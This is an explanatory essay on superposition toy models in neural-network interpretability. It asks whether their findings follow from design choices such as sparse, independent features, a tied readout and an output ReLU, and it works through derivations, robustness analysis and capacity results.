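# Do superposition toy models build their conclusions into their assumptions?

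## What is a superposition toy model, and what does its designer choose?

A superposition toy model is a small neural network that researchers train on invented data to see whether, and how, it stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that a network may represent, such as a curve in an image or the language of a sentence. Elhage, Hume and colleagues built the best-known example at the AI company Anthropic and described it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Their model matters to interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside trained networks, because many of its researchers assume that large models store features in the same way. Researchers know all the features in a toy model because they made them up, whereas nobody has a list of the features in a large model.

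That advantage also raises a worry, because whoever invents the features also decides how many there are, how often they occur, how the network recovers them and what counts as an error. Some of the findings may follow from those decisions and be weak evidence about neural networks in general. We can't judge whether this is so without knowing exactly what the decisions were.

### From polysemantic neurons to superposition

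Interpretability would be easier if each neuron stood for one feature. Some neurons come close, such as those in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular angle. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes another neuron in the same network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to excite it showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and they make a network hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

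Olah and colleagues also found a clue to where such neurons come from. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars from the pattern of windows above wheels. The next layer has no pure car neuron and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They called this mixing superposition, and explained that it frees neurons for other work while later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart, as long as the two do not appear together. Elhage and colleagues trace the idea to earlier work by Arora and colleagues, who suggested that a language model's vector for an ambiguous word may be a sum of vectors for its separate meanings.

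Two mathematical facts make the idea plausible. A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with m. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, can often recover a long vector from a few measurements if most of its entries are zero. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network gives each feature a direction in the space of neuron activations, and the directions overlap slightly, but this does little harm because few features are active at once. With more feature directions than neurons, some neurons must respond to several features.

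A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the example of two features stored along perpendicular directions. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions remain perpendicular and no information is lost. Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence for superposition, and some researchers now dispute even the classic cases. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that researchers, including the *Zoom In* team of which Cammarata was a member, had misread InceptionV1 because faults in its architecture muddled its later layers. A month later Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a language-model neuron contributes two unrelated concepts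 at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In 2022, though, researchers were still trying to explain polysemanticity, and superposition was the leading explanation but had not been clearly demonstrated.

### The model, step by step

Elhage and colleagues imagine a larger network in which every feature has its own neuron. The activations of this imaginary network form the input x, a list of n numbers, and each coordinate xᵢ is one feature. For each coordinate, the computer draws a value uniformly between 0 and 1 with probability p, and otherwise sets the coordinate to zero. This p is the activation probability (the original paper uses S for 1 − p), and features are sparse when p is small.

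The network then compresses x into a hidden vector h of only m numbers:

h = Wx

The matrix W has m rows and n columns. Column i, written Wᵢ, is the direction in which the network stores feature i, so h is the sum of all the columns, each multiplied by the value of its feature. From h the network tries to rebuild the input:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Multiplying h by the transpose Wᵀ measures how far h points along each feature direction. The bias b adds a constant for each feature, and the ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. This readout is tied, meaning it reuses the compression matrix W.

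Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss, a weighted squared error added up over features and inputs:

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The importance weight Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i adds to the loss. In the first experiments, n is 20, m is 5 and Iᵢ is 0.7 to the power i, so the last feature has roughly a thousandth of the weight of the first.

Together, these steps give x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), and most of what the model can do depends on the n-by-n matrix WᵀW. To copy the input perfectly without help from the ReLU, this matrix would need ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. That is impossible when n exceeds m, because the rank of WᵀW is at most m. The network can drop a feature by shrinking its column of W to zero, or it can keep more than m features, which makes some off-diagonal entries nonzero. Those entries cause interference, the contribution that other active features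 make to the readout of a given feature.

Elhage and colleagues count a representation as superposed if WᵀW has no inverse. Taken literally, this definition includes every toy model with more features (n) than dimensions (m), even one that stores m features perfectly and discards the rest. Shi and colleagues use a stricter definition from Prieto and colleagues, which requires that each feature's direction overlap with another's and that a single decoder recover every feature in the set to within a stated error. Only under the stricter definition could a trained network with more features than dimensions fail to achieve superposition.

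### Five features in two dimensions

A simple case has five features and a hidden layer of two numbers, so the columns of W can be drawn as arrows on a page. Elhage and colleagues give the features different importance weights and vary how often they occur. When every feature is always active, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. At p = 0.2 it stores four features as two antipodal pairs, meaning that the two features in each pair point in exactly opposite directions. At p = 0.1 it stores all five, and the arrows point to the corners of a pentagon. The pentagon is regular when the features are equally important and p = 0.05.

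Take a regular pentagon with arrows of length 1 and no bias. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.31. Arrows that are not neighbours are 144 degrees apart and have a dot product of −0.81. Now let feature 1 have the value 1 and all the others be zero. The hidden vector is simply W₁, and multiplying by Wᵀ gives

(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31)

The first number is right. The other four should be zero, so they are interference. The ReLU sets the two negative ones to zero, leaving (1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31). Negative interference therefore adds nothing to the loss when only one feature is active, which is why Elhage and colleagues describe it as "free" in that case.

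The bias can remove the positive remainder. Suppose b is −0.45 for every feature and the arrows are longer, with a squared length of 1.45. Feature 1 then comes out as 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, its neighbours come out as 0.45 − 0.45 = 0, and the copy is perfect. But a feature with the value 0.5 comes out as only 0.28, and anything below about 0.31 comes out as 0. In the trained pentagons, Elhage and colleagues found a compromise in which a slightly negative bias cuts off some of the interference and the lengths of the arrows are adjusted to compensate.

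Two active features cause a much bigger problem. With arrows of length 1 and no bias, setting features 1 and 3 to 1 gives the output (0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0). The largest number belongs to feature 2, which is absent but lies between the two that are present. Subtracting the same bias from every coordinate would leave it the largest. The pentagon still works because two or more features are seldom active together. At p = 0.05, about 77% of inputs contain no active feature, 20% contain exactly one and only 2.3% contain two or more. At p = 0.5, 81% would contain two or more, and the pentagon would be a poor way to store the features.

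Some inputs land on the same point when compressed, and no readout can then tell them apart. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours, placing red, green and blue at 120 degrees to one another in a plane. A dark red (a third of full red, no green or blue) then lands on the same point as a salmon (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue). The compressed code is readable only if the inputs are sparse. If at most two of the three colours may be active, each point stands for one colour, but salmon and white, which use all three, are no longer available.

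### The choices and the reasons for them

Elhage and colleagues state three major assumptions about their data: features are sparse, outnumber the neurons, and vary in importance. They also make other decisions in designing the model.

| Choice | Setting in the 2022 model | Authors' reason |
|---|---|---|
| Features exist and are the input coordinates | One feature per coordinate of x | No ground truth exists for the features of real networks, so the data have to supply one |
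| More features than dimensions | For example 20 in 5, 80 in 20 or 400 in 30 | The world contains more useful features than any model has neurons |
| Sparsity | Usually the same p for every feature, varied between experiments | Most image positions contain no horizontal edge; most words do not refer to Martin Luther King |
| Independence | A separate draw for each feature | No argument that real features are independent; identical, independent features are easier to reason about |
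| Non-negative values | Zero or above | None where they define the data |
| Uniform values | Even spread from 0 to 1 | **"Arbitrary"**, in their own word; an exponential or power law would be just as natural |
| Importance weights | 0.7ⁱ, 0.9ⁱ or equal | Some features help a task more than others, as a floppy-ear detector helps to classify dogs |
| Linear encoder | h = Wx | The superposition hypothesis assigns each feature a direction |
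| Tied readout | Wᵀ | It leaves no doubt about which direction belongs to a feature, and it works in practice |
| Bias | One learned constant per feature | It can supply the average value of a dropped feature and discard small amounts of noise |
| ReLU on the output | Applied to every coordinate | Real networks have an activation function where they compute with features |
| Squared error on all features | Weighted by importance | None where they define the loss |

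These reasons vary in strength. Sparsity and the abundance of features rest on plain observations about images and text, although nobody had measured how sparse the features of a real network are, and Elhage and colleagues list that measurement among their open questions. They justify the experiment's linear encoder by the hypothesis that the experiment is meant to illustrate, but they also argue separately that linear storage suits neural networks, which consist mostly of linear maps and can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step. The ReLU matters most. They train a second model that is identical except that it has no ReLU, and it always keeps the m most important features and drops the others, however sparse the data. Non-negative feature values suit the ReLU readout because a ReLU cannot output a negative number.

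The first row of the table leaves out a harder problem, which is how to define "feature". Elhage and colleagues consider several meanings and tentatively choose a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They concede that this definition is "slightly circular". The problem doesn't arise in the toy model, because its features are whatever the data generator produces.

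The authors call only the uniform distribution "arbitrary". They make a similar admission about a later experiment on computing absolute values, where they picked the sizes and importance weights to show the effect that interested them and keep the plots readable. They also chose which trained networks to display. To get clean pentagons, they had to run the training several times for each setting and keep the network with the lowest loss. For one set of ten-feature models, they trained 1,000 networks per picture.

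Later work keeps most of this design. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same network with independent, equally important features. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses this network to test a method for splitting a network's weights into parts, because the correct parts are known in advance. Ivanitskiy and colleagues keep the network but change the data and the goal. Their active features all have the value 1, and they ask only whether the right coordinates come out nonzero. This question is simpler, and they can prove theorems about it. Shi and colleagues describe the tied readout and the type of decoder as "built-in choices" with quantitative consequences.

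### What the authors found and how far they trusted it

The main result is that the ReLU network stores more features than it has dimensions when the features are sparse enough, while the linear version never does. As sparsity and importance vary, a feature switches abruptly between not being stored, sharing a dimension and having a dimension to itself. When the features are all alike, their directions form regular shapes, such as antipodal pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. A version with a ReLU in the hidden layer can also approximate the absolute values of more features than it could if each neuron served only one feature. Elhage and colleagues call this computation in superposition.

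Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced some of the basic results from an early draft, so a programming error is unlikely to explain those results. But repeating an experiment with the same settings cannot show how those settings affect the results. The Redwood team changed one setting, the activation function, and found that the maps of when features share a dimension looked quite different.

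Elhage and colleagues claim to have directly demonstrated superposition in a "relatively natural setup", where it is the "ground truth" of the network and not just a convenient way to describe it. They are much more cautious about broader claims. Directly below their list of key results, they write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They call the geometry "too elegant to be true" in some ways and see a good chance that it is at least partly peculiar to the toy model. They guess that superposition itself will carry over, along with the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons, but they are far less sure about the shapes and how they form during training.

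The best evidence in "Toy Models of Superposition" that its model is a useful stand-in for real networks is that it agrees with what researchers had already seen of polysemantic neurons. Some of that agreement is weak evidence, because those neurons prompted the superposition hypothesis. A more specific match is that InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are plausibly rarer, but that rarity was inferred rather than measured. The paper lists how realistic the toy models are, and how anyone could tell, among its open questions.

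## What would it mean for such a model to build in its conclusion?

A critic who says that a toy model assumes its conclusion may mean any of three things. The first complaint, derivability, is that the result follows mathematically from the set-up, so training the network revealed nothing new. The second, arbitrariness, is that the result depends on a choice nobody has justified, and a different choice would have given a different result. The third, circularity, is that people cite the model as evidence for something its designers put into it, especially that networks have sparse features and store them as directions.

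These complaints require different evidence, and one can apply to a result when another doesn't. For instance, a theorem that holds for every distribution of feature values follows entirely from its assumptions, but it doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of distribution.

### Derivability

One example is the claim that a network gains by storing two sparse features on one dimension. Suppose the features are equally important, each is active with probability p, active values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the bias is zero. A network that stores only feature 1 copies it perfectly and outputs zero for feature 2. Its expected loss is the probability that feature 2 is active times the average square of an active value, or p/3.

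The network can instead store the two features as an antipodal pair, W = (1, −1). It makes no error when at most one feature is active, because the ReLU removes the negative interference. When both are active, they partly cancel, and each output is too low by the smaller of the two values. The squared errors then add up to 1/3 on average. Both features are active with probability p², so the expected loss is p²/3. At p = 0.05, this is a twentieth of the loss from dropping one feature. A learned bias narrows the gap, since a network that drops a feature can then output the feature's average value, but the pair still has the lower loss whenever p is below 4/7.

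We can learn this by calculation, without training a network. Elhage and colleagues calculated the loss of three arrangements of two features on one dimension, for a range of sparsities and importance weights. They then trained ten networks at each setting and discarded the worst. An abrupt switch between arrangements appears in both the calculation and the trained networks.

The complaint is therefore correct that this result is built into the assumptions, but that is not a fault in itself. The algebra shows that if features are sparse and the readout can filter out interference, sharing dimensions helps. This is informative because it was far from obvious. Linear models never gain by storing more features than they have dimensions, and intuition from them suggested that no network could.

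A derivation can also refute a claim of impossibility. Elhage and colleagues began by asking whether networks can store more features than they have neurons, and wrote that if they can't, the superposition hypothesis "may be comfortably dismissed". A single example of a network that does this, even an artificial one, is enough to show that it is possible. The biologist Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, observed that modellers who want to show that a common-sense expectation need not hold usually start with very simple models, which ignore factors known to be at work and assume symmetries that are rare in nature so that the process is easier to see.

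A simplification that is harmless for one question can make a model useless for another. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, gave the example of early population geneticists, who assumed a constant environment although they knew that environments change. They were asking whether weak natural selection could account for evolution, and a varying environment would only have complicated the model. Later biologists wanted to know what a varying environment does, so they had to include it. Similarly, assuming independent features is good enough for showing that superposition is possible, but it is a poor basis for predicting how a language model arranges features that tend to occur together.

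Being able to derive a result becomes a problem when someone counts the trained networks as extra evidence for it. If algebra guarantees the result, training a thousand networks that display it mostly confirms that the training code works. But a guarantee requires algebra that covers everything the network could do, and the algebra often covers less. For three features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues compared four arrangements that they considered natural and left out a fifth, in which all three features overlap, though training does not restrict the network to those four. Even a complete proof of which arrangement has the lowest loss would not show whether training finds it. An untrained control, such as a network with random weights, shows how much of a result was there before training.

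### Arbitrariness

Every model contains false assumptions, so a critic has to explain why a particular one matters. The philosopher Cartwright (2007), in *The vanity of rigour in economics*, defends some of them by comparing them to Galileo's experiments on rolling balls. Galileo made his plane as smooth as possible to remove friction and isolate the effect of gravity, so it would be silly to object that most surfaces are rough. But Cartwright warns that other unrealistic assumptions are thoroughly misleading, and that economists may find them hard to avoid. Modellers add these assumptions to give a model enough structure to derive a result. The result may then come from the added structure, and there would be no way to tell from the model itself.

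Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, sort a model's assumptions into three kinds. Substantial assumptions describe the mechanism the modeller cares about, and the modeller hopes they are true. Galilean assumptions remove a disturbing influence. Tractability assumptions only make the mathematics manageable. In the 2022 toy model, sparsity is a substantial assumption, independence is Galilean because it removes the effect of correlations, and the even spread of values from 0 to 1 is there for tractability. Some choices fit two of these kinds. The tied readout expresses the substantial idea that a network can recover a feature by measuring activity along its direction, but it also fixes one convenient formula for doing so.

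The usual test is to change the suspect assumption and see whether the result still holds. Levins proposed in 1966 that biologists should study the same problem with several models that share core biological assumptions but simplify differently. If the models agree, the result probably does not depend on any one simplification. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies," he wrote. Philosophers call this method robustness analysis.

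*Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg, 2005) shows how to separate a model's results that depend on a particular simplification from those that don't. In the simplest equations for predators and prey, the two populations rise and fall forever. The equations also imply that a pesticide that kills both species will leave more prey per predator. The average ratio of predators to prey is rb/m, where r is the prey's growth rate, m is the predators' death rate and b measures how well predators turn prey into offspring. The pesticide lowers r and raises m, so the ratio falls. If the modeller adds a limit on the number of prey that the environment can support, the cycles disappear but the pesticide result remains. The pesticide result also holds if the modeller adds a limit on how much each predator can eat.

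Elhage and colleagues ran a similar test on the regular pentagon, the arrangement of five features in two dimensions, by changing how often only one of the features occurs. When it occurs more often, the other four move away from it. When it occurs less often, they move closer, and once it is rare enough, the pentagon collapses into two antipodal pairs and the network no longer represents that feature. So the regular shape depends on the features being equally common, but features still share dimensions when they aren't. Elhage and colleagues see some order here too, because the pentagon deforms gradually before it collapses, but they also write that superposition in real networks is almost certainly non-uniform.

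A result that fails such a test is not always suspect. Fuller (2025), in *Tractability assumptions and derivational robustness, a match made in heaven?*, discusses a criterion that the philosopher James Woodward proposed. Sensitivity to an assumed value is worrying when no evidence favours that value over others, or when the true value probably varies from case to case. Newton's theory predicts the orbits of the planets only if the gravitational constant has the right value, but independent evidence fixes that value and it is the same everywhere. Both worries apply to the regular pentagon, which depends on features being equally common. Nobody has evidence that this is true of the features in a real network, and words and objects plainly differ in how often they occur.

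The output ReLU is a harder case. Superposition disappears without it. Kuorikoski and colleagues point out that modellers can interpret such a failure as a sign either that a convenient assumption was producing the result or that they have found a cause that matters in the real system. Elhage and colleagues take the second view, because real networks also have activation functions. That is a reason to include a nonlinearity somewhere in the model, but a weaker reason to apply one to every reconstructed feature immediately before the loss.

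Changing one assumption at a time is slow, and no one can try every alternative. A general proof does better, because it can show that a result follows without the arbitrary assumptions. Kuorikoski and colleagues note that the pesticide result eventually received such a proof, but they regard this as an exception.

### Circularity

The toy model can't support the claim that large language models have sparse features and store them as directions, because no training run could have contradicted either part of that claim. The data generator supplies the sparse features, and the linear encoder can only store a feature along a direction.

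The toy model's assumptions do not determine how many features the network stores. It could have kept the m most important features and dropped the rest, as the linear version did. The toy model is therefore evidence about what a network does with sparse features, but using it to show that real networks have such features is circular.

Elhage and colleagues mostly avoid this mistake. They argue that because their toy models are ReLU networks, they can fairly conclude that neural networks superpose features "in at least some regimes". Their position is stronger than that of the ecologist, whose equations only describe animals, because a toy model is a real, if tiny, neural network and only its data are a stand-in. They rely on other evidence for the idea that networks store features as directions, such as arithmetic with word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly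 "queen".

Building more toy models does not remove the circularity. Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, made the general objection that perhaps "robustness simply reflects something common among the frameworks", a line Kuorikoski and colleagues quote. If we know that at least one model in a set is true, then whatever they all imply is also true. But usually we know that all of them are false, or don't know whether any is true, and then their agreement proves nothing about the world.

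Levins had already described a case of this kind in 1966. Two quite different population models both implied that a species with a high growth rate will have a smaller average population. They agreed because, in both models, a high growth rate also made an overcrowded population crash faster. Nobody had intended this property, and it may or may not hold in nature. Adding a term for outside predation could reverse the result even in the simpler model. Kuorikoski and colleagues cite another example from evolutionary biology, where the philosopher William Wimsatt argued that many models found selection between groups to be powerless only because they shared a bias.

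The superposition models share many assumptions. Even the variants studied by Redwood Research and by Ivanitskiy and colleagues kept sparse features as the input coordinates and a linear map into the hidden layer. We therefore can't learn from the models' agreement whether real features are sparse and represented linearly.

In his reply to Orzack and Sober, Levins accepted a version of this limit. If a result follows from the models' shared core together with many different versions of the parts that vary, we gain confidence that the core implies the result, but not that the core is true. Evidence for the core has to come from observation, both when the modeller chooses it and when someone tests its predictions. Kuorikoski and colleagues likewise concede that robustness is worthless if the substantial assumptions have no empirical merit. In Weisberg's account, a robust result is a conditional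 with an "other things being equal" clause, and anyone who applies it to a real system must show that the core structure is present and that nothing else interferes.

I think this is the right way to settle the debate for toy models. Robustness analysis can answer the complaint that a model is arbitrary, which concerns the link between C and R, but not the complaint that it is circular, which concerns C.

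Only a prediction that could fail, about data the model was not made to fit, can do that. Orzack and Sober, again as Kuorikoski and colleagues quote them, add that data can test a result only if some of the competing models do not share it.

The pentagon experiment suggests such a prediction, since rarer features got less room there. A researcher could count how often various properties occur in a body of text, which requires no network, and predict that a language model trained on that text will give the rarer ones less room. A rival model in which only importance matters would predict no such pattern among equally important properties. The researcher would also need a way to locate the properties inside the network without presupposing the answer. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as sparse sums of learned directions, will return sparse directions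 to some extent whatever the activations are like, so finding them is weak evidence that the model uses them.

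## Which results can be derived on paper, before any training?

Most of what the 2022 toy model shows about superposition also appears with just two features and one hidden dimension, where every loss has an exact formula. Sparsity, importance and the ReLU have different effects in this small case, and these effects can be separated algebraically.

### Two features in one dimension

This calculation reuses the two features from the earlier one, active independently with probability p and with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model again has no bias, but the loss now multiplies errors on feature 2 by an importance weight I of at most 1. The matrix W has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and the hidden layer is the single number h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

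Dropping feature 2, with W = (1, 0), now gives an expected loss of I·p/3. The antipodal pair, W = (1, −1), still makes errors only when both features are active, and each output is then off by the smaller of the two values. The square of that smaller value averages 1/6, so the pair's expected loss is (1 + I)·p²/6.

Storing two features in opposite directions along one dimension gives a lower expected loss than dropping the less important one when p, the probability that each feature is active, is below 2I/(1 + I). Here I is the importance of the less important feature relative to the other. If the two are equally important, the condition holds for every p below 1. The threshold is 0.67 for I = 0.5, 0.18 for I = 0.1 and about 0.02 for I = 0.01.

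A third option is to give both features the same weight, W = (1/√2, 1/√2). Both outputs then equal the average of x₁ and x₂, so they don't distinguish the features. With equal importance, this aligned arrangement has an expected loss of p/3 − p²/4. That is always less than the loss from dropping a feature, and less than the antipodal pair's loss when p is above 4/7.

| Arrangement (I = 1, no bias) | Expected loss | At p = 0.05 | At p = 0.8 |
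|---|---|---|---|
| Drop feature 2 | p/3 | 0.0167 | 0.267 |
| Antipodal pair | p²/3 | 0.0008 | 0.213 |
| Aligned pair | p/3 − p²/4 | 0.0160 | 0.107 |
| Antipodal pair without the ReLU | 2p/3 | 0.0333 | 0.533 |

The last row shows why the ReLU matters. Without it, an active feature 1 produces the output −x₁ for feature 2, so the antipodal pair makes an error whenever either feature is active. The pair's loss is twice the loss from dropping a feature, and making the features rarer shrinks both losses in the same proportion. Sparsity therefore can't change which is lower. With the ReLU, the pair's loss depends on p² while the loss from dropping depends on p, so sharing must have the lower loss once p is small enough. The threshold for p depends on the importance I but is above zero for any positive I. Even a very unimportant feature is therefore worth storing if it and its partner are rare enough.

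### Values and widths that do not matter

Elhage and colleagues called their choice to spread values evenly from 0 to 1 arbitrary, but it affects the threshold. Shi and colleagues work through the antipodal pair for on/off features, which are always exactly 0 or 1. Two active features then cancel completely, so the pair has an expected loss of 2p², while dropping one feature has an expected loss of p. Sharing therefore gives a lower loss only when p is below 1/2.

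On/off features are the worst case for sharing. When both features in a pair are active, each output is off by the smaller of the two values, whatever the distribution of non-negative active values. The average square of that smaller value can't exceed A, the average square of a single value. The pair's expected loss is therefore at most 2p²A, while dropping one feature gives a loss of pA. With equal importance, the pair has the lower loss for every such distribution when p is below 1/2, so the arbitrary choice of distribution doesn't affect whether sharing is better for rare features.

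A bias doesn't change this conclusion either. It reduces the loss from dropping a feature, which lowers the threshold for evenly spread values to the 4/7 given earlier, but the pair still has the lower loss for every distribution when p is below 1/3.

The argument also extends to networks of any width. The appendix to *Emergent phases of superposition* starts from a network that stores m features at right angles and drops the rest, then places one dropped feature opposite a stored one. Because the new pair is perpendicular to everything else, this removes loss proportional to p and adds loss proportional to p². So if features are independent, equally important and rare, a network without superposition never has the lowest possible loss. For evenly spread values, the comparison gives the same threshold of 4/7 at every width. The added loss would be larger for features that tend to occur together,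 because it depends on how often both are active.

### The phase diagrams and the exact solution

Elhage and colleagues present the two-feature case as a phase diagram, a map of which arrangement has the lowest loss at each combination of sparsity and importance. They vary the second feature's importance, I, from 0.1 to 10 and p from 1 down to 0.01. When I is above 1, dropping the first feature adds less loss than dropping the second, and the threshold becomes 2/(1 + I). In the bias-free calculation, the region where sharing has the lowest loss is therefore a wedge. Its upper limit is p = 1 where the features are equally important and falls to p = 0.18 at both edges of the map.

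As p rises through the threshold, the slope of the lowest available loss drops abruptly from 2I/3 to I/3, and the best weights jump from (1, −1) to (1, 0). But this comparison covers only three fixed arrangements, with no weights in between, so any change in the best weights has to be a jump. Finding out whether the network itself has to jump requires calculating the loss for every possible pair of weights.

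Tom McGrath of DeepMind derived an exact formula for the whole loss surface of the network without a bias, in a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues. He did this by replacing the ReLU with a restriction on the range of integration. Many of the surface's lowest points resemble one of the three arrangements, but the weights can differ in size, and in some places the lowest point moves smoothly as sparsity changes. He used this to explain a blurred patch in the published diagram, near the point where the three regions meet.

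If the antipodal pair's two weights stay equal and opposite but can grow, the loss is lowest when their squared length is (8 − 5p)/(8 − 6p). This is almost exactly 1 at p = 0.05. At p = 0.5 it is 1.1, because slightly larger weights make up for some of the cancellation when both features are active. The extra length lowers the loss only from 0.083 to 0.081.

McGrath also found a region that the three candidates don't cover, where both weights are close to 1/√2. McGrath called this aligned arrangement the "confused feature" regime. It occurs when features are common and both are important, which fits the calculated boundary near p = 4/7. The switch between it and the antipodal pair appears to be discontinuous. Elhage and colleagues replied that they hadn't realised this could be a solution when features are uncorrelated.

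The missing bias explains the confused regime. When features are non-negative and their weights have the same sign, the ReLU never changes its input, so the network is linear. Outputting the average value of a feature it can't store would reduce the loss, but the network can't output a constant without a bias, so it uses the other feature as a poor substitute. With a bias, dropping one feature would give a loss of p/3 − p²/4, the same as the aligned pair's, so the aligned pair would no longer have an advantage. This regime therefore depends on the choice to omit the bias, unlike superposition of rare features.

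For three features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues left out the arrangement in which all three overlap. If the features are equal and rare, this omission doesn't change which arrangement is best. An equilateral triangle, with the feature vectors 120 degrees apart, has a loss of about 3p²/8, while an antipodal pair with the third feature on its own dimension has a lower loss of p²/3. Elhage and colleagues remark elsewhere that the triangle is unsurprisingly the best choice for three equally important and equally sparse features, but in this calculation the antipodal arrangement is better.

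### Capacity and the fourth moment

With many features, each one may receive any fraction of a dimension. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call this fraction the feature's capacity and define it as

Cᵢ = |Wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The sum includes feature i itself. Capacity is 1 for a feature perpendicular to all others and 0 for a feature that the network drops. It is 1/2 for each member of an antipodal pair, 2/3 for each corner of a triangle and 2/5 for each corner of a regular pentagon. Elhage and colleagues call this quantity feature dimensionality.

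For any weight matrix W, trained or not, the features' capacities add up to at most the hidden width m. "Toy Models of Superposition" reported that the total came close to m when features were packed efficiently, and Fred Zhang explained why in a comment published with the paper. A feature's share along a direction in the hidden space is the squared length of its vector's projection onto that direction, divided by the sum of those squared lengths over all features. Its capacity is its share along its own direction, and its leverage score is its largest share along any direction, so its capacity can't exceed its leverage score. Leverage scores always add up to the rank of W, which is at most m.

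The bound makes superposition a problem of allocating limited capacity among features. A network should keep adding capacity to a feature until a little more would reduce the loss further if it went to another feature. If each addition to a feature helps less than the one before, the network does best by spreading capacity out, so features share dimensions. It does best by giving some features a whole dimension and others nothing if each addition helps more than the last.

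Scherlis and colleagues solve this problem exactly for a different toy model. Its task is to compute a single number, the weighted sum of squares y = Σ vᵢxᵢ², using fewer neurons than features, and each neuron squares its input. The weight vᵢ plays the part of importance. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. When arrows overlap, the output contains products such as x₁x₂ that don't belong in the answer. With the best bias, the expected loss is

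(k − 1) Σᵢ (|Wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here k is the fourth moment, the average of xᵢ⁴. The first term penalises wrong weights on the squares, and the second penalises the unwanted products. A large k gives the first term more weight relative to the second, so the network has more overlap.

Once the arrow lengths are at their best values, the benefit of extra capacity for feature i is twice the square of

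(k − 1)vᵢ / ((k − 3)Cᵢ + 2)

The factor k − 3 sets the threshold. If k is above 3, the benefit falls as Cᵢ grows, and features can share dimensions. If k is below 3, the benefit rises, and every feature gets either a full dimension or none. When k is exactly 3, as it is for a normal distribution, equally important features gain the same from capacity however the network divides it.

Sparsity raises the fourth moment, k. For features that are active with probability p and then take values spread evenly between −1 and 1, k is 9/(5p), which is above 3 when p is below 0.6. If active values are always −1 or 1, k is 1/p and sharing requires p below 1/3. But sparsity isn't necessary in this model, because a feature that is never zero but occasionally takes very large values can also have k above 3. For the Laplace distribution, for example, k is 6.

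The solution also gives exact cut-offs for importance. The least important features get no dimensions, the most important get one each, and those in between share. Features share when their importance is between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ, where λ depends on how much capacity is available. The upper cut-off is therefore (k − 1)/2 times the lower one. With evenly spread values, this ratio is 17.5 at p = 0.05 but only 1.3 at p = 0.5, so common features share only if they are almost equally important.

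In the squaring model, a feature's capacity rises steadily through the sharing band. Scherlis and colleagues found that in the 2022 model it often stays near 1/2, the value for an antipodal pair. Importance also affects the two models differently. Suppose six features have to fit into three dimensions and five are equally important. In the squaring model, the sixth always gets its own dimension if it is at least 2.5 times as important as each of the others, however rare the features are. In the 2022 model, it can still share a dimension even when it is orders of magnitude more important.

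The algebra for antipodal pairs explains this difference. Three pairs hold all six features, and errors occur only when both members of a pair are active. Giving one feature its own dimension would leave two dimensions for the other five, and some errors would then occur even with a single active feature. Both models support the claim that importance decides which features share a dimension, but the cut-offs are specific to each model. The threshold of 3 comes from a task with squared activations, centred features and one output.

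### Why equal features form regular shapes

Grouping inputs by how many features are active partly explains the shapes in the 2022 networks. Elhage and colleagues write the total loss as a sum of terms, one for each number of active features (zero, one, two and so on). When features are very rare, the first two terms dominate. The zero-feature term only penalises positive biases, so the arrangement of the arrows depends mainly on the loss from inputs with one active feature.

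Suppose that all features are equally important and equally common, stored features have arrows of length 1, and there is no bias. When one feature is active, the model reproduces it perfectly. The active feature causes an error on another feature only if their arrows have a positive dot product, because the ReLU sets negative outputs to zero. The loss from one-feature inputs is then proportional to the sum of the squared positive dot products. Minimising it means spreading points over a sphere, where a pair adds to the loss only if the points are less than 90 degrees apart, and adds more the closer they are.

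This resembles the Thomson problem of how electrons on a sphere would arrange themselves to minimise their electrical energy. Its solutions include the triangle, the tetrahedron and the square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees), all of which appear in the trained networks. Assuming equal importance and equal frequency makes the points interchangeable. With independence also assumed, pairs of features differ only in the angle between them.

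The packing picture also explains why antipodal pairs are so common. In m dimensions, at most 2m arrows can have no positive dot products with one another, and 2m arrows can do this only if they form m perpendicular antipodal pairs. A network can therefore store two features per dimension with no error on one-feature inputs, but it can't store more without positive interference or a bias that reduces the signal. When Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity of 400 features in 30 dimensions, each stored feature took up half a dimension on average over a wide range of sparsities.

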